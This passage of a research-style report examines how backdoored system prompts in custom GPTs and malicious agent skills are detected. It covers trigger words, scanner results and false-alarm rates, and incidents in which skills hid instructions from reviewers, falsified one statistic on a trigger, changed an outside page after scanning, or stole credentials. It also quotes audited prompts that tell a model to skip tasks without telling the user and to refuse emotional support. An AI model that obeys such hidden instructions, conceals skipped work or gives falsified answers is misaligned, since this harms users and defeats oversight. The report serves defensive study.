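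If there were five clean prompts, zero false alarms would be weak evidence about the true rate. Repeated readings of one prompt mainly test whether the model is consistent, so the sample size is closer to five than to 25. A checker that wrongly flagged 45 percent of clean prompts would have a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the five. The result is therefore compatible with GPT-5.4 having a much lower false-alarm rate than GPT-3.5, or a higher one.

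The clean prompts were probably easier as well, because they set simple tasks such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative. The 198 store prompts came from working assistants, whose prompts are more likely to contain legitimate conditional instructions. No published test appears to have repeated the 2024 experiment on a large set of real prompts with a model from 2026.

In further tests on programming tasks, four recent models almost always flagged prompts that stated a trigger word but often missed prompts written to avoid stating their conditions openly.

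Chen and colleagues also suggest a way to test a condition that the auditor has found by reading. The auditor would write pairs of messages that differ only in whether they meet the condition. If the model behaves unsafely when the condition is met and normally when it is not, the prompt needs further review. This could remove many false alarms, such as the tutor's rule about essays, which would produce only a polite refusal. It would also avoid the main difficulty of logic testing, because the auditor would know from the prompt which input to try. The researchers leave the method for future work, so it has no detection rate yet, and it can only test conditions that someone has already found.

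### When the user cannot read the prompt

Most users of a hosted assistant cannot give its instructions to another model, so Chen and colleagues tested whether the assistant could detect a backdoor in itself. They installed the same poisoned prompts in custom GPTs and asked each GPT to judge, from its observable behaviour, whether it had a backdoor. The GPTs again identified all three of the older types and raised no false alarms. They missed 40 percent of the cases for each of the two reasoning attacks, twice as many as GPT-5.4 missed when it read the prompt as an outside auditor. If there was only one prompt of each type, that is a difference of one reading in five, which could easily be chance.

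This method is also less trustworthy because a GPT starts a conversation with no record of its earlier behaviour, so its answer presumably depends on its instructions. An outside auditor examines the prompt as text, but a user who questions the assistant relies on a model that is already following the suspect prompt.

A company that passes messages from outsiders to a hosted assistant could instead look for triggers in the messages. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ONION, a program that looks for words that seem out of place. When the trigger was a nonsense word, ONION detected it in 96 or 97 percent of cases on three collections of text, 79 percent on film reviews and only 25 percent on phone messages. When the trigger was a sentence structure, detection fell to between 10 and 22 percent. ONION cannot detect a trigger that is a topic, because the message contains nothing unusual. Zhang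 and colleagues also added a line to each message telling the model to ignore any special instruction. With GPT-3.5 and a trigger word, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.8 to 98.5 percent.

*An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) cites a five-month survey of the 10,000 most popular GPTs, which found that nearly 90 percent of their system prompts were exposed. An auditor can have a model read an exposed prompt, but first has to verify that the text is genuine, because an assistant may invent instructions when a user asks for them.

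### Audits of prompts in use

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent audit of real system prompts, examined the prompts of 88 commercial AI products, taken from public collections of leaked or disclosed prompts. The collections' maintainers said they extract a prompt several times in separate conversations and check that the results agree. The auditors also compared the collections with each other and found another copy of the prompt for 50 of the 88 products, though often from a different date or with different parts included.

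Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once for each of eight subjects, including truthfulness, privacy and respect for the user's choices. It was told to include doubtful passages because people would check them later. Six trained reviewers then removed suggestions that the text did not support and could add passages the model had missed. Three experts made the final decision and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed.

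A model and a group of people found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the 88 prompts. Some were conditional. One told the model that if an automated task made no sense, it should skip the task and not tell the user. Another forbade the model to discuss emotional topics and told it to offer no guidance or support if the user persisted. A company wrote these instructions for its own product, perhaps for reasons that seemed sensible at the time, and as far as anyone knows they are not planted triggers. But they show that this kind of review can find stated conditions that work against users in prompts that no researcher had altered.

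The experts could not classify every instruction and set aside 29 passages from 15 products as borderline. One let users override the assistant's default behaviour at any time, which gives them more control but could also let them switch off protections. In an audit of real prompts, the correct answer can therefore be a matter of opinion, and so can the number of false alarms, whereas researchers who plant instructions in a test know which prompts they poisoned.

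Lin and colleagues required the experts to agree unanimously because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation. This rule reduces false accusations but also discards cases in which only two experts saw a problem. The researchers did not plant any known instructions, so the audit gives no detection rate for hidden triggers. They also excluded instructions that define a product's basic function. They propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors, who would keep the text confidential and certify prompts that meet a common standard. This would benefit users of hosted assistants, who cannot inspect the prompts themselves.

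Larger surveys of the GPT Store have looked for other problems. *GPTracker* (2025), by Shen and colleagues, collected 755,297 GPTs over eight months and recorded 28,464 conversation flows. A language model scored the GPTs for misuse and people reviewed the results, identifying 2,051 misused GPTs. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the violations included help with illegal activities, harmful content and links to malicious websites. A tester can often see such misuse in an ordinary conversation, but would miss a hidden conditional instruction unless the conversation happened to trigger it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tested 14,904 GPTs for weaknesses that a hostile user could exploit, but did not test for instructions that a hostile author had hidden.

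The misused GPTs made up 0.27 percent of those Shen and colleagues collected. If hidden conditions were equally common, which no one has measured, about 4.5 percent of the prompts flagged by a check with perfect detection and a 5.8 percent false alarm rate would contain them. That share is 26 times higher than in the example with 300 malicious prompts, but about 21 of every 22 flagged authors would still be innocent.

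## What inspection of agent skill marketplaces found in 2026

An agent skill, like a marketplace prompt, is a set of instructions from a stranger. There is much more field evidence about skills than about prompts, because marketplaces and security companies scanned tens of thousands of skills in 2026. Many of the published figures come from companies that sell protection against malicious skills and benefit commercially if the threat looks serious.

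### From author to agent

In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues describe how skills reach users of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose marketplace is ClawHub. They work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of ClawHub's scanners. A skill is a folder whose main text file, SKILL.md, contains instructions for the agent on how to do a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material. A skill's author uploads the folder or links to a copy stored elsewhere.

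At first, an author needed little more than a SKILL.md file and a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub to publish a skill on ClawHub, according to the security company Snyk. In February 2026, researchers reported several malicious campaigns, and ClawHub added automated screening in response. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and still found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. OpenClaw then banned the accounts involved.

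Three scanners now check each skill. VirusTotal runs about seventy antivirus engines over the files. A static analyser searches the text and code for dangerous patterns without running anything. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which is partly based on a language model, assesses what the instructions would let an agent do. ClawScan then gives these results and information about the skill's origin to another language model, which labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

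After a user installs a skill, the agent loads its full text whenever the skill's description seems to fit the task. According to The Hacker News (2026), the agent then gives that text roughly the same authority as a user's request. The agent may read files, run commands or send messages, so a malicious skill can do more damage than a prompt that only produces false answers.

A skill's behavior can change after someone has reviewed it. The author can publish a new version, or the skill can send the agent to an outside web page whose contents change while the skill's files stay the same.

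### How far the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues examined the latest public versions of 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. ClawScan had labelled 61.9 percent clean, 37.8 percent suspicious and 0.3 percent (206 skills) malicious. "Suspicious" means someone should review the skill before trusting it, for example because it requests more access than its purpose seems to require.

At least one of the three scanners flagged 35,600 of the skills, but all three agreed on only 468. Only one scanner flagged the skill in 82 percent of cases. Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the scanners looking for different things, citing as evidence that VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 14.

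That comparison is misleading because 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector flagged all 14 that it assessed. The results for suspicious skills support their explanation better: SkillSpector flagged 75.3 percent of those and VirusTotal flagged 12.7 percent. But SkillSpector and the final verdict both rely on language models, so they may agree partly because they make similar mistakes.

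The dataset includes no human verdicts, so it does not show how often any scanner was right. The company Workloft ran a small test of SkillSpector on 53 skills that it could check by hand. Churchill (2026) reports in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* that the scanner flagged 39 of the skills and advised against installing 15, almost all of them official plugins.

In a second Workloft test, Alfred and Bob (2026, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*) read all 276 serious warnings that SkillSpector raised about 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. None concerned anything malicious, and 269 were wrong. Some were about skills that quoted a malicious instruction in order to tell the agent to ignore it.

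The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had planted. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 56 percent. Workloft left SkillSpector's language model switched off in both tests, so the full scanner might do better.

### VirusTotal's analysis of 35,878 skills

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal, which also sells security products, judged 6,637 of them (18.5 percent) malicious.

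The verdicts came from an automated process. In February, VirusTotal (2026) had described Code Insight, its tool for reading skills. The tool uses a language model, Gemini 3 Flash at the time, to read the whole package, including any scripts. The model has to report what the skill does, regardless of its description, such as whether it downloads code from elsewhere, accesses sensitive data or contains instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

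The October post gives no false alarm rate. If the process caught every malicious skill but had the 5.8 percent false alarm rate that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-3.5 on prompts, about 1,800 of the 6,637 flagged skills would be harmless.

The 18.5 percent figure is also not the chance that a skill on a marketplace is malicious, because people may be more likely to submit skills that already look suspicious. The set included only some of the skills VirusTotal had seen, since by the end of May VirusTotal had returned results for 65,640 skills on ClawHub alone. It had flagged 8.0 percent of those as suspicious or malicious.

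Other estimates vary just as widely. The security company Bitdefender reported in early February that about 17 percent of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42. Koi, another security company, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or 12 percent. ClawHub's own figure is 0.3 percent, but it covers only skills that were still public in May, after screening had begun, and excludes the large "suspicious" group, some of which another company might have called malicious.

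The table divides the malicious skills in VirusTotal's October analysis by type. The first two rows are calculated from the published share of 62 percent.

| Type of malicious skill | Number | Share of the 6,637 |
|---|---|---|
| Contains malicious code | About 2,500 | 38% |
| Contains harmful instructions but no malicious code | About 4,100 | 62% |
| Hides instructions from human reviewers (overlaps with the rows above) | At least 90 | At least 1.4% |
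| Misbehaves only on chosen questions | Not counted | Unknown |

In most of the malicious skills, a person who read the files could see the harmful instruction or code, although the author might have worded it to look routine. The 90 exceptions exploited the difference between what a reviewer sees on screen and what the agent reads in the file. VirusTotal recommends that reviewers read the raw file instead of the formatted page, and that scanners remove invisible characters before analysing the text.

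The figure of 90 is a lower bound because VirusTotal counted a skill only if the hidden part contained the instruction that its software had judged malicious.

### Conditional triggers among the malicious skills

A skill that steals passwords every time it runs is ordinary malware, even if its author hid the instruction, because the theft doesn't depend on a trigger condition.

VirusTotal describes one skill with a true conditional trigger. The skill retrieves health statistics from the World Health Organization, and a hidden instruction makes the agent report a malaria incidence of zero for Nigeria, whatever the data show. The instruction does not affect other figures. VirusTotal does not say who wrote the skill or whether anyone relied on it. Some of the other skills with hidden instructions were only demonstrations.

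Random queries would be unlikely to hit this trigger, but it is written in the file, so a reviewer can find it by reading the raw text. A tester can also use the organisation's own data as a golden reference, because the skill's answers should match it.

The one example in VirusTotal's analysis proves that such conditional triggers occur, but not how common they are. They could be rare in skills, or scanners could be missing them, especially if they are unstated like the one in the Doppler prompt.

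### A page that changed after the scan

In June 2026, the security company AIR demonstrated how a skill could become harmful without any change to its files. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) names the researchers as Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo and notes that AIR sells security products.

Hoffman and Nevo built a skill that offered to design a web page for a brand. The skill contained no malicious code, but it referred the agent to an outside page, controlled by AIR, for instructions on setting up a design tool. After the skill passed inspection, AIR changed the page, and agents that used the skill followed the new text. The payload was deliberately harmless and only collected the user's email address.

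Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, had marked the skill safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts.

Hoppe traced the skill through public GitHub records and found the file still available in September. He argues that an honest author could have written the same instructions for new software. The only thing wrong was the address, which belonged to AIR instead of the tool's maker. A scanner could flag every skill that links to outside instructions, but this would produce many false alarms because many legitimate skills link to documentation.

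### Clones that turned malicious

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, from August 2026, describes a real campaign in which attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The copied skills' own contents later changed. Zenity also sells security products.

The copies were harmless at first, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Once the copies had many installations, the attackers added instructions to collect passwords and access keys and send them away. Zenity confirmed this by running the skills and watching them steal credentials.

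The registry displayed more than 1.7 million installations for one family of these skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this figure counts downloads, not victims. One person may have installed several of the skills, and some installations probably happened while the copies were still harmless. Archived pages show the family among the registry's trending skills on 11 July, and it was still trending when Zenity noticed it on 1 August.

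The delay resembles that of a hardware trojan with a counter. A chip with such a trojan contains the counter and the payload before the trojan activates, so an inspector could find them. The early versions of the cloned skills contained neither, because the attackers added the harmful instructions later, at a time they chose.

### When an inspector can look

A foundry can also alter a design after the designer has verified it, but the buyer can then inspect the finished chips, as the Bochum researchers did. The gates in an ordinary chip do not change after manufacture, so one inspection of the finished chip covers every change the foundry could have made to it.

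When a skill depends on an outside page, the page's owner can change the text the agent reads at any time. A complete check would have to run each time the agent fetched the page, before it acted on the text. Such a skill is more like an FPGA than an ordinary chip, because an FPGA's circuit can be reconfigured after it has been inspected.

The problem is older than agent skills. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

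### What marketplace measures can establish

Pinning a version keeps one fixed copy of a skill in a user's software until the user chooses to update it. This would have protected people who installed a cloned skill while it was harmless, but not those who installed it later. It would not have stopped AIR's demonstration, because the skill's files never changed and their hash would have matched throughout. Pinning also delays security fixes. The ClawHub checks that Koc and colleagues describe do not include pinning.

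ClawHub has proposed skill signing but had not introduced it by the end of May 2026. To sign a skill, a publisher uses a secret key to compute a code from the files, and anyone can check that code with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved these exact files, but not that the publisher is honest. An attacker can sign a cloned skill with their own key, so the signature helps only if the user knows whose key to expect.

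Signing could help when an attacker takes over an honest developer's account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign, reported by AIR in November, that added ordinary Windows malware to copies of popular skills. The attackers also used a stolen access token to put malware into 20 genuine developers' repositories (online folders of code). If those developers had kept a signing key outside their accounts, the altered files would have failed the signature check.

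Repeated scanning can catch a harmful new version, or an old one that earlier scans could not detect. Workloft scans its skills every night and alerts staff only to findings that no one has reviewed, so they don't get the same false alarm every morning. If harmful changes came at random times, even a perfect scanner that ran once a day would leave each one in place for 12 hours on average. A scanner that reads only the skill's files would also miss a change to an outside page.

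A passing scan can also give false reassurance. In the November campaign, skills.sh still listed one malicious skill with three security audits marked as passed.

Koc and colleagues consider running a skill in an isolated environment the most accurate test, but one that takes a lot of resources to apply to a whole marketplace. The test worked for Zenity because the cloned skills were already stealing credentials. It has the same limit as logic testing, since the skill with the false malaria figure would behave normally unless the tester happened to ask for that figure. A test of AIR's skill would have found nothing until AIR changed the page.

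A marketplace can remove a malicious skill, as Vercel and Microsoft did after Zenity's report, but users still have to delete their installed copies, and other people may have republished the skill. AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the November malware after the original account was gone, and 413 of them were copies of earlier repositories.

Deleting a skill may not undo its effects, because some skills write instructions into the agent's long-term memory. VirusTotal therefore recommends that agents ask the user before a skill changes their memory or configuration files. Similar limits on installing software or sending data could reduce the harm from a malicious skill that every scanner missed. They would not stop the agent from giving the false malaria figure, because it needs no special permission to answer a question.
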